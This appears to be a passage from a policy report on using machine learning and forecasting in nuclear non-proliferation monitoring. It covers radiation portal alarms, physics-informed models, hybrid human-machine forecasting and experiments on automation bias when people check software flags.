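An officer has to resolve each alarm. The vehicle goes to a second inspection, where officers locate the source, try to identify the isotope and check whether the declared cargo explains it. If they are unsure, they can consult physicists at three US national laboratories through the Secondary Reachback programme, which Preston describes in a summary of a student project at Sandia. US officers handle hundreds of thousands of alarms a year this way. Nearly all have harmless causes, and governments worldwide report only a few seizures of nuclear and radiological material.

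### Reducing needless alarms

The simplest remedy is to adjust the alarm settings. CBRNE Central reports that new settings at US ports led to over 230,000 fewer alarms and saved 57,000 hours of work a year, or about 15 minutes per alarm. PNNL (2016), which installed the monitors, adds that 70 percent of the locations with the new settings reported better safety because of reduced congestion. Like the Model Trainer's 98 percent cut in surveillance events, these figures measure labour and do not show whether the monitors became more likely to miss a real source.

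Sandia has designed a portal monitor meant to be more sensitive to threats while sending fewer vehicles to a second inspection (Sandia Lab News (2021)). But replacing more than a thousand monitors is expensive, so researchers also look for ways to get more information from the existing ones.

ERNIE, a project at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, applies machine learning to portal monitor data to help distinguish harmless radioactive cargo from smuggled material. A truckload of tiles raises the radiation count along its whole length, while a small source raises it briefly. The change in the count as a vehicle passes can therefore help separate the two even if the totals are equal. A program can combine this pattern with the rough energy information from a plastic detector.

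Another approach, which the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Learning to Enable Cost-Effective Detectors at Borders* describes, separates the radiation into its sources. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the energy patterns of known materials, the software looks for amounts a₁, a₂ and so on that reproduce the measured pattern y:

y ≈ a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + background.

If granite alone explains the measurement, the vehicle can go. If the best fit also includes some weapons material, the software flags the vehicle. The researchers point out that a smuggler might hide such material in a load of granite or cat litter. Unmixing is therefore more useful than a program that labels each load by its main source, which would correctly label the load "granite" and miss the weapons material. For the same reason, an officer should not clear an alarm merely because the declared cargo is radioactive.

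Testers can measure how many needless alarms each of these programs removes by using years of harmless traffic. There are almost no recordings of real smuggling, so to measure misses they have to drive a test source through the monitor or add a simulated source to recordings of ordinary cargo. A program that detects all 100 such sources could still have a miss rate of up to 3 percent, and that limit applies only to the kinds of source and shielding the testers thought of.

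### Building physics into the model

When real examples are this rare, developers can use domain-aware methods, which give a model some of what physicists already know so that it has less to learn from data. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) sorts these methods into five overlapping groups. Developers can use expert knowledge to choose a model's inputs, generate synthetic data, combine machine learning with other kinds of mathematical model, or impose constraints that the answer has to satisfy. They can also use "soft" labels, which give a probability instead of a firm yes or no.

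Idaho National Laboratory's workshop report, *Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection*, describes an example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where researchers wanted to detect when a plant was dissolving irradiated material, using gamma rays from the gas in its chimney. They used known decay chains, the sequences in which one isotope turns into another, to choose which isotopes the model should analyze. They used the isotopes' half-lives to decide how long a stretch of data to include. An isotope with a half-life of one hour falls to about 6 percent of its original amount in four hours, so its signal would be hard to find among the irrelevant data in a window of several days.

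Another Oak Ridge team identified equipment in a building from its electrical signals. These signals contain harmonics, which are multiples of a basic frequency. When the team built this relationship into a neural network, accuracy rose from 7 to 83 percent. The gain was large partly because the original network did so badly. The data were also of high quality, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere.

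Another weakness is that a model may learn the background of its training data along with the signal. To address this, a PNNL team trained a network to detect the electromagnetic signal of a turbopump while penalising it for using features that revealed where a recording came from. The network made about 25 percent fewer errors than an ordinary one, and the features it relied on matched those that experts had identified.

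Borders and colleagues report a warning from the workshop that models without knowledge of physics will suffer "spectacular failures in the wild". The examples show only that such knowledge can help a great deal when data are scarce. That knowledge can also be wrong or incomplete. If an expert chooses a model's inputs on the assumption that a plant will use a standard chemical process, the model may miss a plant that uses a different one.

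NET-VISA is also domain-aware. Its developers built in standard travel times for waves passing through the Earth, rather than making it learn them from scratch. They used past data mainly to estimate what the physics leaves uncertain, such as how sensitive each station is and how far real arrival times stray from the predicted ones.

### What each system can learn from

NET-VISA can learn those details because the analysts' list includes more than 100 earthquakes a day. Earthquakes and explosions both send waves through the ground, so the software can use earthquake data to learn to detect and locate either one. Earthquake data is less useful for learning to recognise a nuclear test. The six North Korean tests are the only known nuclear tests since 1998, and by the earlier calculation, detecting all six is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39 percent. All six were also well above the detection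 limit, so they provide little evidence about whether the network would detect a small or muffled test.

Daily alarms at border radiation monitors give a program many examples of harmless sources, such as ceramic tiles and patients treated with radioactive medicine, but almost none of weapons material. The program can therefore learn in detail what harmless traffic looks like, but it has to learn what a threat looks like from physics and simulation.

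Analysts at the data centre review the whole automatic bulletin and look for events missing from it, so their corrections show both false alarms and misses. Border officers examine only the vehicles that set off an alarm, so they see the false alarms but not the misses.

The centre can also return to old data when someone raises a new suspicion. It has archived about 30 years of recordings, so Kitov could look for a test that may have taken place in June 2020. A port can store its monitor readings too, but once a truck has driven away, nobody can open it to check the reading.

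## Combining human and machine forecasts of proliferation events

Seismic stations and border monitors detect events that have already happened. Agencies also have to prepare for what may happen next, such as a missile test or a state's withdrawal from inspections. If a state might expel inspectors within three months, the IAEA would want to verify as much as possible before then, and a national agency might order more satellite images. How much effort to put into preparation depends on how likely the event is.

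Analysts often express likelihood in words, which readers interpret differently. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, recall that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion a 30 percent chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers' interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

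A numerical forecast avoids this confusion, and people can later check it against what happened, which may be one reason experts resist giving one. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock says that prominent forecasters have little to gain from explicit numbers and can lose status if they are wrong. US intelligence agencies have funded much forecasting research, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, attempts to add probabilities to their analysis failed largely because of internal politics.

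### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if the question has a deadline and a clear answer. 38 North's *Using Forecasting Methodologies to Look to the Future* (2024) gives the example of whether North Korea will conduct another nuclear test before March 2025. The usual measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the result. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the probabilities given to the possible answers, and o is 1 for the answer that turns out to be right and 0 for the others, then

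B = (f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + …

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. On a yes-or-no question, a person who always answers 50 percent scores 0.5.

In early 2026, 41 people forecast whether North Korea would test a missile in February or March (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will North Korea conduct a missile test*, 2026). Their final combined forecast was 98 percent for yes and 2 percent for no. North Korea tested a missile, so the forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, was (0.98 − 1)² + (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0008. Without a test, it would have been 1.92.

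The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose an event's true chance is q and a forecaster says p. The forecaster's average score on a yes-or-no question is then

2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the second term, which reflects how unpredictable the event is. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

### How SAGE combined people and machines

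In 2017, IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, launched the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which three research groups built systems that combined human and machine forecasts. One system, SAGE, was led from the University of Southern California. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports on SAGE's main trial, which ran for eight months in 2019 and included 398 questions and 1,085 people. The participants were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts.

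About 45 percent of the questions had an obvious data series. For one about the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019, software read the question, found past prices and extended the series with ARIMA, a statistical model that predicts a series from its recent values and forecast errors. The software then converted the prediction into a probability for each answer.

Questions such as whether two states will sign an agreement have no data series. *SAGE*, an earlier description of the system, explains that for some of these questions the software matched the question to a code for its type of event and counted how often similar events had occurred. Participants saw the result in a heatmap. The models for questions without a data series covered few questions or performed poorly.

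The organisers assigned 538 people to a control group on a separate platform and randomly split SAGE's 547 participants into three groups that received different amounts of help. The table shows their individual scores, adjusted for question difficulty. Zero is average, and lower is better.

| Group | People | Help shown, where available | Mean score | Score that the best quarter beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
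| Control | 538 | None | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Data | 190 | Charts of past data | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| Model | 158 | Charts and a machine forecast | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| Interactive | 199 | Charts and adjustable machine forecasts | 0.002 | −0.508 |

On average, people who saw machine forecasts did no better than the control group. The best forecasters did benefit, perhaps because they could tell when to trust the model. Participants in the interactive group rarely used the extra controls.

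SAGE then merged the forecasts, starting with the human ones. It kept the most recent 40 percent of these on each question and gave more weight to people who had been accurate, had updated often in small steps, or had explained their reasoning at length.

Next, SAGE corrected the human average for caution. An average of many forecasts tends to be too close to 50 percent because each person knows only part of the evidence. A common remedy is to replace the average p with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a is greater than 1. With a = 1.5, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 78 percent. SAGE's most accurate version made only a slight adjustment of this kind, and only late in the trial.

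Only then did SAGE add the machine forecast. It counted this forecast as equal to eight people of average skill if the question had a data series, and four if it did not. Leaving out the differences between people, the merged forecast is

P = (nH + kM) / (n + k),

where H is the corrected average of n people's forecasts, and the machine's forecast M counts as k people. If ten people average 30 percent and the machine says 60 percent with a weight of eight, the result is 43 percent. With 100 people it would be 32 percent, so the machine matters most when few people have answered.

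### How much the machines added

The best SAGE method had an average Brier score of 0.3065, about 10 percent better than the 0.3398 of the best method that used only the control group. Little of this improvement came from the machine forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that a better way of averaging the control group's forecasts would have produced 31 percent of it. Adding the SAGE participants' forecasts brought this to 97 percent, and the machine forecasts supplied the remaining 3 percent.

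Machine forecasts also had an indirect effect, because some SAGE participants had seen them on screen. However, SAGE's best method drew on both groups, so it had about twice as many people as the control method, which may explain part of the gain. In a narrower comparison, limited to questions that the strongest machine model covered, the combined forecast of people who could see machine forecasts had a 6 percent better Brier score. Merging in the machine forecasts improved it by another 2 to 3 percentage points. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself.

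Beger (2019), a paper on the same competition, describes a group of volunteers who performed well with charts but no machine forecasts. Motivated people may get most of the benefit from seeing the past data.

SAGE is easier to justify as a way to save labour. When Benjamin and colleagues randomly deleted some participants' forecasts, accuracy fell less if machine forecasts were included. An agency with few analysts and many countries to follow would similarly be short of human forecasts.

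Benjamin and colleagues do not say how many of the 398 questions were nuclear, or whether the gain held for those questions. They found no consistent differences in accuracy by topic, but a handful of nuclear questions would hardly affect that comparison. The forecasts and questions are public, so researchers could check both. USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020) mentions one relevant success. In April, participants predicted that North Korea would launch a missile before July, and it launched one in May.

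### Language models catch up with skilled forecasters

SAGE's models needed data series, whereas a language model can read the news and estimate the chance of almost anything. Until recently, though, language models were clearly worse at this than superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the two. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101. The superforecasters' score was 0.081. (ForecastBench counts only one of the two outcomes, so its scores are half as large as they would be on SAGE's scale.)

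A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. That test used questions whose answers were already known, so the system could have found some answers while searching the web. By July 2026, several systems had reached the same level on questions about the future, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often concern one-off events.

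Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, makes the same point.

Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid this problem because professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. From late 2024 to mid-2025, a team of the best AI systems trailed ten professionals by 9 to 20 points per question on the platform's scale, where zero means equal accuracy. Metaculus reports that the gap was 1.25 points over 99 questions in spring 2026. By summer it was 0.26, far too small to show that either side was better (Wilson, 2026, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.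 The spring questions included a nuclear category, but Metaculus does not score it separately.

### When merging helps

These results change the case for merging human and machine forecasts. In SAGE, the best combination of human forecasts was slightly more accurate than the machine forecasts, and the two did well on different questions. If the machine is at least as accurate as the people, merging can make the forecast less accurate.

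Suppose a person's forecasts are typically off by a and a machine's by b, and let r be the correlation between their errors. The average squared error of a simple average of the two is

(a² + b² + 2rab) / 4.

Suppose a person's forecasts have an average squared error of 0.16 and a machine's have one of 0.09. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, averaging the two forecasts gives an average squared error of about 0.08, slightly better than the machine alone. If the correlation is 0.9, the result is about 0.12, and the agency would do better to use the machine's forecast alone.

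*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in forecasts of how well business ventures would do, combining the best human expert with the best model gave a less accurate ranking than the model alone. Including weak AI systems can also make a combined forecast less accurate. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, while the top ten almost matched them.

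People can also consult a model before making their own forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 991 people became 24 to 28 percent more accurate with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now far out of date. The benefit may depend more on the person than on the model. In a small pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), the person's abilities predicted joint accuracy and the model's benchmark scores did not. This fits SAGE's finding that only skilled forecasters gained from seeing machine forecasts.

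If all the analysts consult the same model, their errors become more alike, and averaging their forecasts corrects fewer of them. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the group less accurate. An agency could avoid this by recording each analyst's forecast before showing them the machine's.

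### Rare events leave little to score

None of these forecasting tests shows that people or machines can forecast the events that matter most for non-proliferation. North Korea last tested a nuclear weapon in 2017. In autumn 2024, a crowd gave an 18 percent chance of another test within six months (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024)). There was no test, so the forecast scored 0.065. A forecast of 1 percent would have scored 0.0002. This does not show that 18 percent was wrong, because an event with that probability fails to happen more than four times in five.

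Experts and skilled forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear risk. Williams and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among experts, 1 percent among superforecasters and 10 percent among members of the US public.

Scoring the forecasts will not settle this disagreement. If the true chance is 1 percent, a forecaster who says 5 percent loses an average of only 0.0032 points per question, about a tenth of SAGE's gain over the control group. Researchers would need 59 such periods without a catastrophe, or nearly 1,200 years, to reject the 5 percent estimate at the usual level of confidence.

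A system that merges forecasts still has to produce a single number. Giving the superforecasters more weight because of their record makes sense only if skill at predicting elections and prices carries over to nuclear war. The correction for caution can change the result just as much. With a = 1.5, it turns the experts' 5 percent into 1.2 percent, almost the superforecasters' figure, without any new information about the risk.

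Supporters of forecasting can reply that smaller events happen often enough for forecasts of them to be scored. Forecasts of missile launches, inspectors' access to a site and the size of a declared uranium stockpile could all be checked regularly. Some proliferation questions also have a deadline that makes them possible to score. For example, the median expert in the 2024 survey gave Iran a 25 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030. Before it ended, the RAND Forecasting Initiative had a topic on Iran's nuclear programme and scored its question on North Korean nuclear tests month by month.

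This is a good way to identify careless forecasters, but frequent events can be too easy to predict. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) warns against questions that make it too easy to appear skilled. North Korea conducted more than 272 missile launches from 2012 to 2025, or about 19 a year. If they had occurred at random, the chance of at least one in any two-month period would be about 96 percent. The crowd's forecast of 98 percent was hardly better than this simple calculation. Monthly scores on the same nuclear-test question also overlap, so a year of them is much less informative than scores on 12 separate questions.

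Agencies could break a rare event into steps, such as a state expelling inspectors, then enriching uranium to weapons grade, then testing a device. If the chances are 20, 30 and 40 percent, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all three is 2.4 percent. Forecasters would get regular feedback on the first step, but they could score their forecasts of later steps only in the few cases where the earlier ones had happened.

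Some of the most important questions may never be resolved. If a forecast gives a 10 percent chance that a state has a hidden enrichment plant, and nobody finds one, the forecast may stay unscored indefinitely. The Federation of American Scientists notes that IARPA's forecasting tournaments favoured questions that were easy to resolve over questions that were more relevant to policy.

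## How well people catch the machine's mistakes

An agency can average a person's probability forecast with a machine's, but an inspector can't average two answers about whether an image shows something relevant. The inspector has to decide whether to accept the software's answer, so the safety of a hybrid decision system is limited by how well people notice when the software is wrong.

Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. A person may accept a false alarm because the software raised it, which psychologists call an error of commission. A person may also overlook something relevant because the software did not flag it, which is an error of omission. Errors of omission are usually worse in safeguards, because they can let a diversion go unnoticed.

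### Looking for a T among Ls

Sandia, the US laboratory that built the Inspecta assistant, has run the most detailed experiments on this question for safeguards. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) used a standard visual search test. Each picture shows ten grey letters on a cloudy grey background. The target is a T with an exactly centred crossbar, and the other letters have off-centre crossbars that make them look a little like Ls. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk had to say whether each of 120 pictures contained the target, which was present in 72.

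In the first experiment, 37 people did this without help. They judged 80.2 percent of the pictures correctly, found about 74 percent of the Ts and took about five seconds per picture.

For the second experiment, the team added blue boxes to the pictures. It told participants that a machine learning program had drawn the boxes around Ts and that they might not always be right. The researchers had actually placed the boxes themselves, to control the number and kind of errors. They divided 208 people into six groups, for whom the supposed program was right on 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 95 percent of the pictures. A third of the errors were boxes on pictures without a T, a third were Ts with no box, and a third were boxes around an L when the T was somewhere else in the picture.

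The boxes made people more accurate overall. Even the group whose machine was wrong half the time judged 87 percent of the pictures correctly, and the group with the best machine reached 97 percent. The table shows how three of the groups did when the machine was wrong.

| Machine's accuracy | Pictures judged correctly | False boxes rejected | Ts found without a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 80% | – | 74% |
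| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

In all six groups, people found fewer than 70 percent of the Ts that the machine had missed. People without a machine found 74 percent, so a missing box seems to have made a T harder to find than if there had been no boxes at all. The two figures come from separate experiments, but the difference in participants strengthens the result, because the team recruited only workers with a record of high-quality work for the second experiment, and they should have done better than the first group.

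A false box is much easier to catch, because a person only has to look at the letter inside it. Even so, people rejected significantly fewer false boxes when the machine was right 95 percent of the time than when it was right half the time, apparently because they had stopped checking. The fall from 67 to 52 percent for Ts without a box is less certain, since each person in the 90 percent group saw only four such pictures.

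In the group with the worst machine, participants who overestimated its accuracy judged 67 percent of its errors correctly, compared with 85 percent for those who estimated it correctly. This doesn't prove that too much trust caused the mistakes, because people who notice few errors will naturally conclude that the machine is good.

### Changing the errors and the instructions

In a third experiment with 587 people, Matzen and colleagues varied the mix of the machine's errors. They dropped the quality requirement to get enough participants, and performance fell. When all the machine's errors were misses, people found 48 percent of the missed Ts with a machine that was 70 percent accurate and 37 percent with one that was 90 percent accurate. When all its errors were false boxes, people rejected 78 percent of them with the less accurate machine and 64 percent with the more accurate one. Both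 declines could be due to chance.

False alarms may help keep people alert. When a machine was right 90 percent of the time and its errors were one-third false boxes and two-thirds misses, people rejected half of the false boxes and found 26 percent of the missed Ts. When the proportions were reversed, they rejected 89 percent of the false boxes and found 44 percent of the missed Ts. Only the improvement on false boxes was statistically significant.

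The last two experiments, with about 300 people each, tested whether different instructions would help. The table shows the share of missed Ts that people found. Each range covers three groups, whose machines were 70, 80 and 90 percent accurate.

| What the instructions emphasised | Missed Ts found |
|---|---|
| Judge all pictures correctly | 20–30% |
| Pictures with a T matter most | 28–35% |
| Pictures without a T matter most | 36–51% |
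| Look out for any machine error | 35–41% |
| Look out for false boxes | 19–38% |
| Look out for missed Ts | 30–32% |

People did best when they were told that identifying the pictures without a T was most important. They seem to have taken this as a reason to search every picture that had no box, and they spent longer on those pictures. A general warning about machine errors helped somewhat, but a specific warning about missed Ts had no significant effect.

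An inspectorate might therefore get better results by asking inspectors to confirm that unflagged footage shows nothing relevant than by reminding them that software can miss things. But even in the most successful group, people overlooked about half of the Ts that the machine had missed.

### Cooling towers and nuclear experts

Safeguards work requires specialist knowledge, unlike recognising a T. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, describes a similar experiment with photographs of real structures. The target was a hyperboloid cooling tower, a wide concrete tower with curved sides, found at many power stations. Other pictures showed smokestacks, windmills or plumes of steam. The simulated machine was right 80 percent of the time. The team compared Mechanical Turk workers, whom it called novices, with a small number of nuclear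 fuel cycle experts from Sandia.

Correct boxes helped both novices and experts. When the machine was wrong, novices did worse than they had without it, while experts did about as well as they had without it. False boxes had done little harm in the letter experiments, but *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that they clearly reduced accuracy on photographs without a cooling tower. A person who isn't sure what a cooling tower looks like can't easily tell that a box is wrong. *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, also by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, reports that novices relied on the machine more than experts did for the hardest images.

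The experts' results are encouraging, since inspectors and analysts are experts too. But the comparison was a small case study and could easily have missed a modest harm. Gastelum and colleagues also expect that safeguards staff will sometimes have to assess equipment they do not know well, and may then decide more like novices. An undeclared plant with an unusual design could put them in that position. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, a 2022 paper from Sandia, recommends testing such aids in the setting where people will use them, especially if the target is hard to define.

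Expertise may protect less against a machine's mistakes when the judgement is harder. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) studied derivative classifiers, technical experts who review documents for classified information. The experts were more confident when they followed wrong suggestions from an interactive model than when they correctly disagreed with it. If safeguards analysts react the same way, an agency can't rely on them to ask for a second opinion when a model has misled them.

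### What happens to 10,000 images

Suppose an agency has 10,000 images, of which 100 are relevant. Its software flags 95 percent of the relevant images and 5 percent of the others. These rates are close to those of the best simulated machine in the letter experiment, which put boxes on 68 of the 72 Ts and false boxes on two of the 48 pictures without a T. The software flags 95 relevant images and 495 irrelevant ones, so only 16 percent of its 590 flags are correct.

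The number of relevant images the agency misses depends on what people do with the 9,410 images the software did not flag.

| What people do | Relevant images missed | Final miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Check only the flagged images | 5 | 5% |
| Check all images independently and find 74% of the relevant ones the software missed | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| Check all images, but find only half of the relevant ones the software missed | 2.5 | 2.5% |

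For independent checking, the calculation is 0.05 × 0.26 = 0.013. The third case is close to what Sandia found with a machine that was right 90 percent of the time. All three cases assume people recognise every relevant image the software flags.

Checking every image takes much longer than checking only the flagged ones. At five seconds per image, the flagged images take about 49 minutes and the others another 13 hours. If people find 74 percent of what the software missed, they will find 3.7 relevant images in those 13 hours, or one every three and a half hours. If they find half, they will find one about every five hours. They will also raise false alarms. In Sandia's test without a machine, people wrongly reported a T in about 10 percent of the pictures that had none. At that rate, they would add about 940 false alarms.

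This is why agencies are tempted to check only what the software flags, as inspectors mostly do with the Joint Research Centre's Model Trainer.

The 1.3 percent figure is probably too optimistic, because people and software often struggle with the same images. The Sandia team matched its images so that the machine's errors were no harder to see than its correct answers. This was a good way to isolate the effect of a missing box, but it removed the difficulty that people and software would share in practice.

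A bigger difference is the base rate. In the letter experiments, 60 percent of the pictures contained a target, compared with 1 percent in this example and often far less in real monitoring. Matzen and colleagues point out that people are more likely to overlook a target when targets are rare.

The base rate also affects how much people trust the software. In the letter experiment's 95 percent group, 68 of the 72 boxes were correct, so participants had good reason to trust a box. An inspector who works through 590 flags soon learns that five in six are false. All but 5 of the 9,410 unflagged images are irrelevant. The inspector is therefore unlikely to accept a false alarm without checking, but may dismiss a correct flag too quickly and will see little reason to search the unflagged images.

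Inspectors might still do better than the participants, who earned $2 each and had little reason to try hard. Inspectors are trained and know that a missed item could matter. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which mistakes people tend to make than of how often an inspector would make them.

### Choosing between false alarms and misses

Lowering the threshold at which software flags an image reduces misses but increases false alarms. Gastelum and colleagues advise developers of safeguards tools to accept more false alarms, because people can reject a box drawn around the wrong thing much more easily than they can find a target the software didn't box. An analyst who is unsure about a flag can also ask a colleague, who may dismiss it and explain why.

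A simple rule shows how far to lower the threshold. Let p be the probability that an image is relevant, M the cost of missing a relevant image and F the cost of checking an irrelevant one. Leaving the image unflagged has an expected cost of pM, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The software should flag the image if pM is larger, which means that

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the software should flag anything with at least a 9 percent chance of being relevant. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. CTBTO staff used the ten-to-one ratio when they set up NET-VISA.

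Suppose a lower threshold raises the share of relevant images that the software flags from 95 to 99 percent, and the share of irrelevant ones from 5 to 20 percent. The software now flags 2,079 of the 10,000 images, and fewer than 5 percent of those are relevant. People have to check 1,485 more false alarms to find four more relevant images. At five seconds per image, the extra checking takes about two hours, which is worthwhile compared with the nearly 14 hours needed to check everything.

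But the calculation assumes that people check 2,079 flags as carefully as they check 590. If they recognised all 95 relevant images among the 590 flags but only 96 percent of the 99 among the 2,079, they would find 95 both times, despite the extra work. A little fatigue is enough to cause that drop of four percentage points.

Matzen and colleagues cite studies in which people became less willing to act on alerts from a system with many false alarms. In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, participants followed a moving target while watching for automated alerts. They did worse with a system that produced too many false alarms than with one that missed things, partly because they made more errors on correct alerts. An inspector with a backlog of other work is in a similar position.

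Sandia found that false alarms kept people more alert, but only about one box in ten was false in its test, compared with 19 in 20 flags at the lower threshold. The advice to prefer false alarms is sensible as long as people have time to check them properly. An agency could find out how many false alarms are too many by measuring how many correct flags its staff dismiss at different thresholds.

Gastelum and colleagues also recommend that developers aim for reasonable accuracy instead of pursuing small improvements, because even a machine that was wrong half the time helped people find Ts. This advice is harder to apply when relevant items are rare. That machine put false boxes on 20 of the 48 pictures without a T. At the same rate, software would raise more than 4,000 false alarms in the 10,000-image example, so small reductions in the false alarm rate matter much more there than they did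 in the experiment.

### Automation bias in security decisions

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examines automation bias in a military setting. It cites two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile system's automated identification, and excessive trust in it, helped cause three deaths.

Researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. After answering, they usually received a recommendation that they believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

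Participants with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer on the algorithm's advice. They did so at an estimated rate of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. People with more background in AI also made better use of the advice. Among those who had done poorly in practice rounds, the share of changes that were for the better rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background increased.

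If the same is true of inspectors, a short introduction to AI could make them trust it more before they learn when not to trust it. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different backgrounds, so their results do not show what training would do.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0 percent of the time and the cadets 3.9 percent. These figures include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as how well they had done when practicing.

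The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the algorithm or analyst was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when testing was described as still under way. This distinction made little difference to the public. Military training may explain the contrast, but the cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

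People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. A safeguards inspector would make the same kind of mistake by dismissing a machine's correct flag.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably too high. They analysed almost as many trials as there were easier rounds with algorithmic advice, so their analysis seems to include many rounds in which the person already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

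These experiments measure errors of commission. Participants always answered before they saw the machine's answer, and the experiments could not test whether people overlook things that a machine fails to flag. An inspector who starts from a list of flags has not formed an independent opinion first, and the main danger is that an item is missing from the list. The cadets' good results therefore have limited relevance to software that filters images.

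### Teams that do worse than the machine alone

A much larger body of research compares people, machines and combinations of the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments. To compare results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is essentially

g = (A − B) / s,

where A and B are the average scores of two groups and s is the typical spread of scores within a group. A positive g means that the first group did better.

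People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23). The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between fixed options, as inspectors do when they decide whether an image is relevant.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

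People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when the machine is wrong. This fits the results for Sandia's nuclear experts and for SAGE, where only the best forecasters benefited from seeing machine forecasts.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers also tested the AI alone.

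Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This suits monitoring because software can search thousands of images quickly, while an inspector can compare an unusual event with the operator's declaration. The studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, so the idea is promising, but agencies would still need to test it.

These findings mean that putting a person at the end of the process can make it less accurate, particularly if the person is worse at the task than the software, but this is not a reason to let the machine decide alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing the human-AI combination with people alone is useful when full automation is unacceptable for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

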